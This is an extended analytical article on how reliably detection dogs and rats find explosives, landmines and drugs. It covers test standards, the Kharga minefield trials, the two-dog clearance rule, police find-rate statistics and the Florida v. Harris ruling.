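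An unusually demanding pass mark is not a good explanation either. In *Insights from the field*, a survey of 62 American handlers of explosives dogs, 74% said that their dog had a certificate from a national organisation. NAPWDA, which the survey gives as an example, allows one error in 12. If teams can pass that test but find only half the explosives in this one, the tests must differ in something other than the pass mark. In this test, the teams could not work out the number of targets from published rules, and they were searching for samples that were not their own.

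Some features of the trial may also have made it harder than the standard requires. Teams had three minutes for each room, whatever its size, but the standard allows about three minutes for the smallest permitted room and up to 18 for the largest. Karpinsky and colleagues also suggest that heat, tiredness and nerves may have contributed to the poor results. Heat was probably not the main cause, because the western teams worked at about 14 to 21 °C and did roughly as badly as the southwestern teams, who worked at 32 to 36 °C.

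The searches were single-blind, so the two evaluators who watched every search knew where the explosives were. After each call, they told the handler whether it was correct. If they unintentionally gave handlers hints, the teams' true hit rates may have been even lower. The evaluators left the explosives in the same places for every team. Some handlers complained that earlier dogs had left distracting traces, though a dog might equally have been drawn to a spot where others had stopped.

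### Explosives that dogs rarely meet

The dogs' performance depended heavily on the explosive. Karpinsky and colleagues identify the six explosives only by number, to avoid publicising weaknesses. Teams at the three sites found Explosive 2 in 87%, 74% and 64% of cases, while Explosive 6 had the lowest hit rate at all three. Four of the six are difficult or expensive to obtain, and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year, when they go to another agency to renew their certificates. One handler told the survey's interviewers, "If you are private, you're never going to have access to that stuff".

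If lack of practice is the problem, dogs should improve after even a little exposure. Some hit rates did change between the first and second days, but much of this apparent learning and forgetting may have been due to a difference between rooms and parcels. The researchers hid Explosive 5 in a parcel on the first day and in a room, which was probably easier, on the second. Its hit rate rose from 8% to 50% at the southwestern site and from 25% to 74% at the southeastern site. They moved Explosive 2 from a room to a parcel, and its hit rate at the western site fell from 92% to 35%.

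Explosive 4 is a fairer comparison, because it was in both line-ups and in a parcel on both days. At the southwestern site its hit rate rose from 28% to 74%, but the improvement could be due to practice with parcels as much as to practice with the explosive.

The survey suggests other gaps between training and testing. Ninety per cent of the handlers trained for more than four hours a week, so most were not neglecting their dogs' training. But 26% used no formal training guide, 44% had never heard of Standard 092, and only 14% said their dog had been certified under it. Awareness of the standard may be lower among all handlers, because the researchers recruited through social media and dog-handling associations, which probably reached the better-informed ones.

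### Sealed parcels

The most striking failure was in the parcel search at the southwestern site, where the researchers filled the boxes with packing material and office supplies and taped them shut. Only one of 20 teams (5%) found the parcel with Explosive 4 on the first day, and eight of 12 (67%) found it on the second. At least seven teams must have missed it on the first day and found it on the second. Many handlers said that they did not normally train with closed boxes.

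At the southeastern site, the researchers folded the boxes shut without tape and put only the explosive or distractor inside. Seven of ten teams found Explosive 4 on the first day, and all ten did on the second. The tape probably explains part of the difference between the sites, but the packing material could have mattered too, and the southeastern teams were better in general.

A team that trains only with folded boxes can look excellent in a test that also uses folded boxes. Bunker and colleagues describe habits that revealed how the dogs had been trained. Some dogs punched the middle of the lid with their noses, apparently because a folded box opens there and releases a strong smell, but this doesn't work on a taped box. Others gave up on the parcels and searched the furniture, where they had been rewarded more often in training.

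The short training that Bunker and colleagues gave 13 teams was meant to correct these habits. It more than doubled the teams' hits, but their false alerts also rose from 5 to 14. Each team had eight parcels without explosives, so the false alert rate went from about 5% to 13%, above the limit in Standard 092. The number of teams that found both explosives without a false alert rose from none to three.

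The researchers think the training may have taught the dogs to respond to weaker and less certain smells, and the frequent targets may have made them expect one. If so, further practice with blank parcels and distractors might reduce the false alerts again. Nobody has tested this yet, or checked how long the improvement lasts.

### More hits and more false alerts

The sites in the study by Karpinsky and colleagues showed a similar trade-off. The southeastern teams had the highest hit rate but also the highest false alert rates, at 13% in the standard's searches and 15% in the scenarios. The southwestern teams had false alert rates of 6% and 7%, and found fewer explosives.

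A team's hit rate can rise because the team gets better at telling explosives from other smells, or because it becomes more willing to call an alert when the dog's behaviour is unclear. Greater willingness also produces more false alerts, and the researchers suspect that it explains the difference between the two sites. It can't explain the whole difference, however, because the best team overall came from the southeast and had a false alert rate of only 6%.

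For explosives, too many alerts may be better than too few, because a missed bomb can kill people. But when bombs are rare, most alerts can be false. Suppose one bag in 10,000 contains a bomb, and a team that just meets the standard alerts to 90% of bombs and 10% of harmless bags. Only about one in 1,100 of its alerts would be correct. Guards who have opened hundreds of harmless bags may start to ignore the dog. Real teams probably give far fewer false alerts at ordinary luggage, since testers choose distractors that are likely to tempt a dog.

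Marker pens and anti-static bags drew the most false alerts of any distractors. Trainers label containers of explosives with marker pens and store explosives in anti-static bags, so some dogs had probably learned these smells as part of the target. The dogs also alerted to empty delivery devices, the containers that the researchers used to present the samples. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the dogs knew the devices from training. But one handler told interviewers that her dog had never seen a delivery device and had alerted because the device was unfamiliar. Each explanation could be true for some of the dogs.

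Several handlers asked for a list of the distractors that might appear in a test. A list would help them prepare, but their dogs would learn to ignore the items on it, and the test would no longer show how the dogs react to an unexpected smell.

### Does a good score predict good work?

Teams that did well on the Standard 092 searches also tended to do well in the realistic scenarios. The eight best averaged 79% on the standard and 86% in the scenarios, where four of them found every target. Most of the weak teams did poorly in both. Karpinsky and colleagues conclude that a good result under the standard may predict success in real operations.

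This is useful evidence, but it mainly shows that two kinds of test agree. The same teams took both on the same days, at the same site and in front of the same evaluators. The scenarios also had only five or six hidden targets, which makes a team's score unreliable. Two teams that found 36% to 50% of the targets in the standard's searches scored 100% and 80% in the scenarios, and a couple of lucky finds could explain that.

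In both kinds of test, the dogs also found something more often than they would in real work. One handler told the interviewers about searching 500 cars and finding no explosives. A two-day test can't reproduce that, so a good score does not rule out the decline that Gazit's dogs showed on the empty path. Some handlers also thought their dogs did better on the second day because the dogs had got used to the building. On a real call, a team may have to search a building it has never seen.

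Dogs that search for bed bugs have done much better in a controlled test than in real searches. In 2008, Margie Pfiester, Philip Koehler and Roberto Pereira reported that trained dogs were 98% accurate at finding live bed bugs that the researchers had hidden in hotel rooms. In 2014, Richard Cooper, Changlu Wang and Narinderpal Singh reported on 11 commercial teams that had searched flats with natural infestations. All the handlers believed that their dogs would find at least 95% of infestations. On average, the teams found 44% and gave false alerts in 15% of the flats without bed bugs.

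The people who checked the flats may have overlooked a few insects, so some of the alerts counted as false could have been correct, but that would not explain the misses. The two studies used different dogs, and those in the earlier study may have been better. But the flats also had furniture, food, residents and old traces of insects, and the bugs were wherever they had settled. Certified teams did no better in the flats than uncertified ones, and teams that worked on several days got quite different results from day to day. A certificate from a single good day would therefore have been a poor guide to how a team performed in the flats.

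Tests can mislead customers, but having no tests is worse. Russell Ebersole ran a Virginia company that supplied bomb dogs to US government agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. As far as anyone knows, no bombs arrived at the buildings his teams guarded, so a dog that could not detect explosives would have seemed to be doing its job. In 2002, government testers hid dynamite, TNT and C4 in vehicles at a Federal Reserve site, and his dogs failed to detect them. A federal jury convicted Ebersole of fraud in 2003, and a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

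## Acting on an alert and on silence: mine clearance

Once a mine dog team has passed its test, people risk their lives on its results, especially when a dog does not alert. Deminers dig where a dog alerts, but where two dogs have searched without alerting, the authorities may hand the land back to farmers without any digging.

Inspectors can search part of the cleared land again. South Sudan's standard, the National Mine Action Authority's *National Technical Standards and Guidelines* (2025), treats the discovery of explosive ordnance in any inspected square metre as a critical failure. Searching a sample again would expose a team that leaves mines all over a field, but it would probably miss a single mine. If one mine remains in a hectare, which is 10,000 square metres, inspectors who search 1,000 of them have a one in ten chance of finding it. Confidence that the land is clear therefore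 has to come mostly from how the team trained and searched.

### Lebanon's procedure

The Lebanon Mine Action Center's 2023 guide details such a procedure. A dog new to the country first spends at least a month training with its handler to get used to the local mines, ground, weather and vegetation. Smith recalls that, without such a rule, companies flew in dogs trained on another continent to search for devices the dogs had never encountered.

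The dog's test uses real examples of the mines it will have to find, buried at the depths it will face in the field. Staff must bury them at least three months beforehand so that the odour has time to reach the surface and the traces of digging have time to fade. Otherwise a dog could pass by finding disturbed soil, as the dogs in Zuckerman's experiments apparently did. In a dry place, three months may not be enough. *Detection of Landmines by Dogs* (McLean, Sargisson and Mansfield, 2005) describes a test field near Kabul where some of the digging was still visible after six months. The researchers scratched 10 to 15 extra marks into each strip of ground so that the dogs could not use signs of digging to find the mines.

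Staff place a piece of metal weighing no more than 15 grams under each target, presumably so they can find the target again with a metal detector. They also bury pieces of metal with no target above them. A dog that alerts to these has learned to find metal, or perhaps disturbed soil, instead of explosives.

Every working day starts with a health check and a detection test, and handlers must refuse to work if they lack confidence in the dog. These rules guard against using a dog that is ill, tired or bored. However, the dog in the Mozambican accident had passed a ten-minute test that morning. A short test can include only a few targets, and a dog that misses half of all mines will still find both mines in a two-mine test a quarter of the time. The test also shows little about how the dog will perform in the minefield if the test mines lie in different soil.

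The guide advises against using dogs in strong wind, in cold weather or on wet ground, but it gives no limits for any of these. In Bosnia, Norwegian People's Aid set temperature limits of 5 °C and 30 °C, whereas dogs in Afghanistan were still working at 34 °C. According to McLean and colleagues, nobody had established the temperatures at which dogs stop finding mines reliably.

Two dogs then search the same ground in different patterns. Where deminers have cut the vegetation by hand, for example, the first dog goes back and forth and the second works sideways along the strip. This keeps the second dog from following the first dog's trail and makes it less likely that both will skip the same patch. The organisation must map which two dogs searched each area and in which direction. If a mine turns up later, the map shows what other land those dogs searched.

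When either dog alerts, deminers search the surrounding area by hand. The right size for this area depends on how close to a mine dogs alert, and rules differ. At the time of the tests near Kabul, Afghan deminers searched a square two metres across, centred on the alert, so they could miss a mine little more than a metre away. In Cambodia, twelve of APOPO's dogs passed a national test in April 2025 that required alerts within 1.25 metres of a target. The Lebanese guide mostly leaves the size to each organisation's approved procedures.

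Finally, the second dog's handler must be prepared to walk over the land. Smith wants the handler to step on all of it. Even then, the walk is a poor test of the ground, because a person's weight does not normally set off an anti-vehicle mine, the kind dogs had searched for before the seventeen accidents in Herat.

### Twenty rats in Cambodia

Mine detection rats need accreditation too. On 5 December 2025, APOPO (2025) announced that 20 of its rats had passed an external assessment in Cambodia and met the international standards for mine action. Two Cambodian mine action bodies oversaw the assessment, which tested the rats under working conditions. Twenty-four rats had arrived in the country, but APOPO had already chosen four of them for demonstrations at its visitor centre.

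The announcement does not give the number of mines in the test or the rats' scores. Before they leave for another country, the rats must also pass a blind test, which APOPO describes in two ways. APOPO's *24 New Mine Detection Rats Arrive in Cambodia* says that only independent evaluators know where the targets are, and that a rat must find all of them without a false alert. Another APOPO page says that the head supervisor knows the locations and that a rat may give one false alert in 400 square metres. The extra false alert hardly matters, because it only means some digging. Who knows the locations matters more, because a supervisor has more reason than an outsider to want the rats to pass.

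Smith objects that rats cannot learn to search systematically. He says their legs are too short to cross cut undergrowth in a straight line, so handlers have to drag them back and forth on a harness. The accreditation is some evidence against his objection, because rats that left much of the ground unsearched would probably have missed mines, provided the test had enough of them. It is weaker evidence about rough ground, since APOPO describes its rats as working in prepared search areas.

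Several rats can search the same ground, just as several rats sniff the same sputum sample. *Rats to the Rescue* reports a trial in which three rats together had a success rate of 95%. The researchers divided each test area into small squares and scored each square by the strength of the rats' alerts in or near it. The resulting map included weak signals that a simple count of alerts would have left out. But the combined success rate does not show how much the second and third rats contributed.

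### The Kharga trials

The most detailed evidence on why dogs miss mines comes from Kharga, an abandoned golf course 15 km north of Kabul. In 2002 researchers laid 114 deactivated mines there, at depths from the surface to 25 cm, in 30 strips of 40 by 8 metres. Thirty-nine working dogs searched the strips in five trials, in October 2002 and in April, June, July and September 2003. Only one dog searched each strip in each trial, and nobody told the teams their results.

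McLean and colleagues wanted the dogs to miss some mines so that the missed mines could be compared with the found ones. They buried more than half the mines at 15 cm or deeper, below the international standards' default clearance depth of 13 cm, and had the dogs work for longer than usual. They therefore warn against using the results to judge how reliable mine dogs are in general. The comparison between months is more useful, because the mines stayed in the same places throughout.

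In October 2002, after years of drought, the dogs found 78% of the mines. The hit rate was lowest in the April and June 2003 trials, which took place shortly after heavy rain. In late September, almost four months after the last heavy rain, it had recovered only to 60%.

A later article on the same trials, *Environmental Determinants of Landmine Detection by Dogs* (Sargisson, McLean and colleagues, 2012), gives average scores of 1.23 for October and 0.03 for June. These scores probably mean that the dogs found about 77% of the mines in October and 51% in June. The formula printed in the article uses base-10 logarithms, which would give hit rates of about 94% and 52%, a much larger drop. But the researchers probably used natural logarithms, since these give the 77% for October, which is close to the 78% in the original report.

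The rain seems to have caused two problems. In April, laboratories detected explosive chemicals in the soil over only 20% of the mines, compared with 46% in October, so the dogs probably had less to smell. In June, the laboratories found them over almost every mine, but the rain had spread them around the field. Many dogs could apparently smell explosives but could not find the source. Some searched the same small area for up to five minutes, often downhill from the mine or along a drainage channel.

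Most handlers had little idea that runoff could carry the odour of a mine. Some moved dogs on because they were taking too long, and so missed mines the dogs would have found. Others tugged on the lead to make the dog sit, and it sat where it was, sometimes too far from the mine for deminers to find it. After the researchers demonstrated the problem, the Afghan dog centre changed its rules. If deminers found nothing in the two-metre square around an alert, they now had to search a four-metre square.

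The larger square makes the search safer but much slower. In one strip, a dog found all four mines but also gave 11 alerts more than two metres from any mine. Under the new rule, deminers might have had to search up to 192 of the strip's 320 square metres by hand, in which case the dog would have saved them little work.

Across the field, 62% of alerts in October and 83% in April were more than two metres from a mine. The researchers counted these as false, but many were probably responses to real explosive residue. In samples from the last three trials, the soil at these spots contained about as much TNT as the soil over mines the dogs found, and more than the soil over mines they missed. Residue does not explain all of the false alerts. One handler worked a dog so intensively that it alerted on almost every line it searched.

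At Kharga, unlike in the laboratory experiments by Aviles-Rosa's team, the dogs' behaviour gave handlers little warning of a miss. The dogs moved at about the same speed and held their noses at about the same height whether they found a mine or missed it, so a handler could watch a dog search well and still not know that it was passing over a mine.

The time of day may also matter. The dogs found 70% of the mines they searched for in the first hour of work and 56% of those they searched for later. Sargisson and colleagues suggest that dogs in dry regions should rest during the second hour after dawn, when evaporating dew has carried off the odour that gathered overnight but the air is still humid. The evidence is fairly weak, because the pattern varied from month to month and was clearest in April.

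### What a second dog adds

At Kharga only one dog searched each strip, but real clearance normally uses two. If each dog misses 20% of mines and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. This assumes that the second dog is as likely to find a mine that the first has missed as it is to find any other. If some mines are harder than others for every dog, the misses will be correlated. For two dogs with the same miss rate m and a correlation r between their misses:

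chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If the two dogs' misses have a correlation of 0.3, both dogs miss about 9% of the mines (0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16). The second dog then misses 44% of the mines the first missed, instead of the 20% it would miss if their misses were independent.

The table applies the formula to the Kharga hit rates. The results for two dogs are calculated, and the field was unusually difficult, so we can't use them to predict how many mines a real team would leave behind.

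| | One dog misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with a correlation of 0.3 | Both miss, if they always miss the same mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 20% | 4% | 9% | 20% |
| Kharga, October 2002 (dry) | 22% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| Kharga, June 2003 (after rain) | about 50% | 25% | 33% | 50% |

A team that measured its dogs in the dry season might expect two of them to leave 5% of the mines undetected. After heavy rain, which makes both dogs worse at the same time, each would miss half the mines, and together they would leave 25% even if their misses were otherwise independent. Adding a third dog that also missed half, independently of the others, would still leave 12.5%, more than twice as many as two dogs leave on dry ground.

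Weather alone would not produce a correlation as high as 0.3. Pooling equal numbers of searches from the dry month and the wet one would produce a correlation of only about 0.08. The rest would have to come from other things the dogs have in common, such as mines that are hard for any dog to smell. The dogs at Kharga had particular trouble with two types, the small Type 72 and the TC-6, a plastic anti-tank mine. When clearance teams searched the road from Kabul to Kandahar with several odour-based methods in 2003, the TC-6 was involved in 22 of the 31 recorded incidents of missed mines. Soil samples from Kharga suggest a possible reason, because the soil over TC-6 mines contained much less explosive than the soil over the other anti-tank mines, but the TC-6 may simply have been the most common mine on the road.

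McLean and colleagues think that when one dog misses a mine, that is probably among the best predictors that the next dog will miss it too, since the cause often lies outside the dog. The tuberculosis rats showed a similar overlap. McLean and colleagues add that no study had shown that two dogs find more mines than one, and that demining organisations chose to use two mainly because of cost.

The trials also provide some evidence that a second search is worthwhile. The dogs found 43% of their mines when they first crossed them, 20% on the way back along the same line and 37% on later passes. So a dog that misses a mine once may find it on another pass. But these figures may overstate what a second dog adds, because handlers chose which lines to repeat and may have repeated those where the dog had already shown some interest.

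The danger that remains after two silent searches also depends on how many mines there were to begin with. Suppose that one in 50 boxes, each ten metres square, contains a mine, and that the dogs never alert in an empty box. If each dog independently misses 20% of mines, about one in 1,200 of the boxes where both stay silent will still contain a mine. With a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, the risk rises to about one in 560. With the same correlation and the miss rate from June 2003, it rises to about one in 150, or one mine per 1.5 hectares. If mines were ten times as common, each of these risks would be at least ten times as high. This higher risk is a good reason for the Lebanese rule that dogs should not be the main search method in dense minefields.

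Adding a different method may help more than adding another dog. A metal detector, for instance, is unaffected by how much odour reaches the surface, although it works poorly in iron-rich soil. In the Balkans, where the soil is often wet and heavy, a machine works the ground before dogs check it. The Lebanese guide allows this only if the machine has not set off or broken up any explosives, because scattered fragments would confuse the dogs.

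### Smith's criticism and the reply

Andy Smith bases his criticism of mine dogs on accident records. He knows of at least 22 accidents in which a dog missed a mine, and they involved nine organisations, so one bad programme cannot explain them. He is most troubled that dogs sometimes miss the same kind of device that they found an hour or a day earlier. The HALO Trust, a demining charity, went further and decided in 2003 that dogs were too unreliable to use.

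Accident records cannot show how often dogs miss mines, because they do not include the mines that dogs found. But Smith's argument does not depend on this rate. He says that land is either clear or not, and that a single dog's search can never give enough confidence to call it clear. He supports using two dogs on leads, with a handler who then steps on all of the ground. He points out that the database contains no accident after such a search, which is encouraging, but he warns against concluding much from a lack of recorded accidents.

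Other methods also miss mines. McLean and colleagues cite trials in which prodding the soil was unreliable below 7 cm, even in ideal conditions, and metal detectors became much less reliable at depths much shallower than 13 cm. A fair comparison would therefore test dogs and the methods that would replace them in the same ground.

Another reply is that dogs are only one tool among several. The Lebanon Mine Action Center says that a mine dog "cannot clear anything". It helps deminers find explosives, as a metal detector does, but the deminers must then locate, uncover and destroy each one. APOPO presents dogs and rats as tools to use alongside manual deminers. It considers dogs best suited to large areas with scattered mines and to ground with a lot of scrap metal.

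This answer works well when a dog alerts, because people then check the spot, but it is much weaker when the dogs stay silent. Under the same Lebanese guide, land that two accredited dogs have searched without alerting may be ready for release, and deminers need not search it. Smith and the guide both describe this as one of the best uses of dogs, because it spares deminers a great deal of work. But it also means that people rely on the dogs more after silence than after an alert, while checking them less.

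Organisations could measure how well the two-dog rule works. They would need to bury test mines in the local soil months in advance, run blind trials in which pairs of dogs search for them in both dry and wet weather, and count how many of the first dog's misses the second dog finds.

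## Auditing the field record: drug dogs and the courts

Each time police search someone after a drug dog's alert, they learn whether they can find any drugs, a result that deminers rarely get. A force that records these results can calculate its find rate, the share of searches after an alert that turn up drugs. This rate directly estimates an alert's predictive value on the street, where nobody controls how many people are carrying drugs.

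The field record can't show what the dogs miss. Officers seldom search people the dog didn't alert to, so a dog that missed half of all carriers could have the same find rate as one that missed none. Most forces also don't count the people their dogs sniff without alerting, so nobody can calculate a false alert rate.

### Searches in New South Wales

In 2002 a new law in the Australian state of New South Wales authorised police to use dogs to screen people for drugs in public places. It required the state's ombudsman to review the first two years. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006), 17 dogs gave 10,211 alerts, and police searched almost everyone the dogs had singled out. They found drugs in 26% of cases, mostly small amounts of cannabis. The law's main aim was to catch suppliers, but the searches led to only 19 successful prosecutions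 for supply.

The find rate ranged from 7% for one dog to 56% for another. Some of that difference may be due to where the dogs worked, since more people probably carry drugs to festivals than to pubs. Police found drugs after 23% of alerts in pubs and other licensed premises, 39% at dance parties, and 59% during a two-day operation around a music festival in January 2004.

A scientist told the Ombudsman that the dogs were doing little better than chance, since about 35% of Australians in their twenties had used an illegal drug in the past year. This comparison is unfair to the dogs, because most people who have used a drug in the past year are not carrying one when they get on a train. A fair comparison would require searching randomly chosen passengers at the same stations, which the law does not allow.

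The table shows some later official figures. Those for all searches come from the NSW Police Force's *Statistics for searches, detections and admissions following drug dog indications*.

| Period | Searches after an alert | Number | Drugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2002 to February 2004 | All | 10,211 | 26% |
| 2011–12 | All | 14,619 | 27% |
| 2014–15 | All | 14,254 | 30% |
| 2015–16 | All | 10,215 | 42% |
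| 2018–19 | All | 12,025 | 31% |
| 2014 to 2023 | Strip searches only | 6,716 | 40% |
| 2024 | Strip searches only | 355 | 61% |
| 2025 | Strip searches only | 213 | 62% |

The jump in 2015–16 came mostly from fewer searches. Police made about 4,000 fewer than the year before and found drugs 4,294 times, up from 4,208. Handlers may have stopped calling their least convincing alerts, or police may have changed what they recorded.

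Official figures for overlapping periods disagree, so recording practices may have changed. InDaily's *‘Obscene’ number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023) reports police figures of more than 94,000 searches between 2013 and June 2023, of which nearly 71,000 found nothing, leaving roughly 23,000 finds in ten and a half years. But the police force's yearly series has more than 24,000 finds in the six years to June 2019 alone, so police can't have counted the same thing in both.

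The strip search figures for 2014 to 2023 come from Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025). The report calls the use of drug dogs ineffective, but its data are more favorable. Strip searches that followed an alert found drugs 40% of the time, compared with about 11% for the other 75,755 strip searches. The dogs may not explain this difference, since police strip-search people for many reasons and may have had other grounds for suspicion when a dog alerted.

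The latest figures are in the NSW Parliament's *4984* (2026), a written answer to a question from a Greens politician. The find rate has risen to about 62%, but strip searches after an alert have fallen from an average of 672 a year in the earlier decade to 213 in 2025. Officers may now be choosing more carefully whom to strip-search. The figures don't show whether alerts in general have become more reliable, because they leave out everyone whom police searched less intrusively.

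Police policy has also changed. Under the guidelines in 2006, an alert alone counted as reasonable suspicion to search someone. The Ombudsman disagreed because the searches rarely found drugs. Under the procedure that Redfern Legal Centre quotes in 2025, an alert alone is not enough, and officers must also question the person and observe their behaviour. The centre says that officers still wrongly rely on alerts.

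Some searches that police attribute to a dog may not have followed an alert. In 2025, Raya Meredith told the state's Supreme Court, in a class action over strip searches at music festivals, that a dog had sniffed in her direction and walked on. Police stopped her anyway, strip-searched her and found nothing. If officers record such a search as following an alert, the dog's find rate falls even though the dog gave no signal.

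### Alerts on Illinois roads

Illinois collects data on traffic stops to study racial profiling. The Chicago Tribune's *Drug-sniffing Dogs In Traffic Stops Often Wrong* (2011) analysed the suburban police departments' figures for 2007 to 2009. Police found drugs or drug paraphernalia after 44% of alerts overall, but only 27% of alerts at cars with Hispanic drivers.

The data were patchy. The state had not defined an alert, only six departments averaged at least ten alerts a year, and neither the Chicago police nor the state police reported any. The numbers for single departments were also small. In McHenry County, officers found something in 32% of 103 searches but in only one of eight involving Hispanic drivers, a gap that could easily be chance. In Naperville, the figures were 47% overall and one in 12 for Hispanic drivers, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

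The dogs could have been good at detecting drugs and still had a find rate below half, if few of the cars they sniffed contained drugs. Rice and Velasco, in *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds*, report that police dogs searching in their usual training environments gave correct alerts more than 90% of the time and false ones less than 10%. By the formula for predictive value given earlier, a dog with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alert rate would have a find rate of 44% if about 8% of the cars it sniffed contained drugs.

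The lower rate for Hispanic drivers has at least two possible explanations. Officers may have brought dogs to Hispanic drivers' cars on weaker grounds, so that a smaller share of those cars contained drugs. If only 4% did, the same dog's find rate would fall to 27%. Or handlers may have expected to find drugs in these cars and cued the dogs, as the handlers in the church experiment may have done at the paper markers. A count of the sniffs that led to no alert would help decide between these explanations. If fewer Hispanic drivers carried drugs, the dogs should have alerted to their cars less often than to other cars, whereas cueing would make them alert more often. Either explanation would mean that innocent Hispanic drivers bore more than their share of the searches.

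HuffPost obtained a record of both sniffs and alerts for one Illinois State Police dog unit over 11 months in 2007 and 2008. The dog sniffed on 252 occasions and alerted on 136 of them, or 54%. Police found a measurable quantity of drugs after about 35 of those alerts, or 25.7%.

Low prevalence cannot explain these numbers. If 4% of cars contained drugs, a dog with the accuracy that Rice and Velasco report would have a find rate of about 26%, but it would alert to only about 13% of cars. This dog alerted four times as often. Even if every car it did not alert to was free of drugs, it alerted to nearly half of the cars in which police found none or did not look. Either a great many of these cars smelled of drugs that were no longer there, or the team gave far more false alerts than dogs do in controlled tests.

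### When the drugs have gone

When a dog alerts and police find nothing, handlers usually say the dog smelled leftover odour. On this view, the dog was right, because it learned to respond to an odour that can remain after someone has smoked, sold or moved the drug.

Dogs can alert to a scent left by something that is no longer there. For the Tribune's reporters, the trainer Alex Rothacker rubbed a bag of marijuana against a cinder block in a wall, and two German shepherds promptly alerted to the block. That was a demonstration with fresh residue and dogs he had trained himself. Dogs that search for corpses provide better evidence. *Cadaver dogs* (2008) describes a test in which three dogs from the Hamburg police searched for pieces of carpet that had picked up the scent of two recently dead bodies. For contaminated surfaces of this kind, *Synthetic Cadaver Odorants and the Sulfur Gap* gives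 hit rates of 75% to 100% and false alert rates of at most 9%, up to 65 days after the exposure. Drugs have different odours, so the 65 days may not apply to them.

Police can also miss drugs. A handler in New South Wales told the Ombudsman's researchers that officers had searched a man and found nothing, even though the handler had told them to check his bread roll. The handler went back, pulled the roll apart and found about ten grams inside.

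New South Wales police put their dogs' accuracy at about 70%. They counted a dog as correct when the search found drugs, which happened in 26% of searches, and also when the person had no drugs but admitted some contact with them. The same method would give an accuracy of 84% to 92% when applied to the yearly figures for 2011 to 2019.

The admissions are poor evidence. In the records that the NSW Ombudsman audited, about a fifth came from people who said only that they had been, or might have been, near others who were smoking. Police headquarters said it knew of no scientific evidence that this could cause an alert, but officers often suggested it to people as the reason for the alert. Others admitted using drugs weeks, months or more than a year earlier.

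There was also no comparison group, because police did not ask the people the dogs ignored whether they had used drugs or been near anyone smoking. Many of them would probably have said yes. If 60% of the people a dog ignores would make the same admissions, a 60% admission rate among the people it picks out is no evidence that it smelled anything.

The residual odour argument also makes it very hard to show that a dog has made a mistake, even when a search finds no drugs. If the person admits contact with drugs, that explains the alert. If they deny it, the handler can conclude that they are lying, as one handler told the Ombudsman's researchers.

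This affects training as well. Police said that handlers fed their dogs only after a search had confirmed the drugs, but observers saw handlers usually feed them after any alert, even a mistaken one. Some handlers later stopped feeding their dogs when police found nothing. One of them thought this had confused her dog, which had previously been fed after every alert.

When a dog alerts to residue alone, it has smelled correctly, but the person searched has no drugs. Such an alert can be a poor reason to search someone, since it is not an offence to smell of cannabis. Queensland's police minister said in 2005 that dogs trained under the state's new law would not learn to detect cannabis, because too many people in New South Wales had been searched for a smell they could have picked up in a nightclub.

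### Separating residue from mistakes

A useful test would have dogs search places that have never held drugs, such as new cars straight from the factory. Testers would hide drugs in a few of the cars without telling the handlers which ones. Provided the testers had not contaminated the other cars, an alert at one of them could not be a response to old residue. The alert rate at those cars would show how often dogs alert falsely for reasons other than residue.

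Testers could also leave drugs in some cars for a known time, remove the drugs, and have blinded teams search the cars hours, days and weeks later. Matching cars would hold only empty packaging, handled in the same way. This would show how quickly the dogs stop responding to leftover odor. If they rarely alerted after a week, an admission of drug use last month would probably not explain an alert today.

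These tests would show whether residue can cause an alert, but not how often it does on the street. To estimate that, police could swab cars where the dog alerted but officers found nothing, and cars where the dog did not alert, and have a laboratory analyse the swabs without knowing which is which. The soil samples from Kharga served a similar purpose. A laboratory could still miss traces that a dog can smell, so a clean swab would not prove that the dog was wrong about a particular car.

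A second dog would not distinguish very well between these explanations. In 2006 Redfern Legal Centre proposed that police search someone only if a second dog also alerted. If the second handler did not know about the first alert, this rule would remove many errors caused by cueing. But both dogs would respond to the same residue, so their agreement would not show that the person still had any drugs.

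### Florida v. Harris

In June 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired number plate. Harris seemed very nervous and refused to let him search it. Wheetley walked his dog Aldo around the truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the drugs that Aldo had learned to detect, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, but Wheetley searched the truck and found nothing of interest.

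Harris argued that the court should exclude the evidence because the first alert had not given Wheetley probable cause, the level of suspicion that US police need for such a search. Wheetley replied that Aldo had probably smelled methamphetamine that Harris's hands had left on the handle. This was plausible because Harris had admitted he regularly made the drug at home and could not go more than a few days without using it.

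The Florida Supreme Court sided with Harris in 2011, holding that training and certification alone could not show that a dog was reliable. A record of how often police found nothing after the dog alerted could reveal a handler who cued the dog, or a dog that could not tell residual odours from actual drugs. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. The court concluded that an officer without full field records could never have good enough reason to trust the dog, and required the state to produce such records in every case.

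In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Florida v. Harris*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that probable cause requires only a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime, which courts must judge from all the circumstances. A fixed checklist conflicts with that rule because one missing document would defeat the state's case, however strong the rest was. Kagan noted that a dog new to the job could never satisfy the Florida court.

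Kagan then argued that field records are usually a poor guide to a dog's reliability. They omit most of the dog's misses, and they may greatly overstate its false alerts, since the dog may have smelled residue or well-hidden drugs that the officer failed to find. In a controlled test, the testers know where the drugs are, so they can count both kinds of error. The Court therefore held that a judge may presume that a dog's alert provides probable cause, unless other evidence conflicts, if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after a controlled test or the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested its ability to find drugs.

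The defendant can still challenge the presumption. The defence may argue that the certification standards were too lax or the test methods faulty, question the officer about the dog's results in tests and in the field, and call its own experts. It may also argue that a particular alert was unreliable, for example because the officer cued the dog or the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. Harris's lawyer did not question Aldo's training at the original hearing, and the Court refused to consider the objections to it that Harris raised later.

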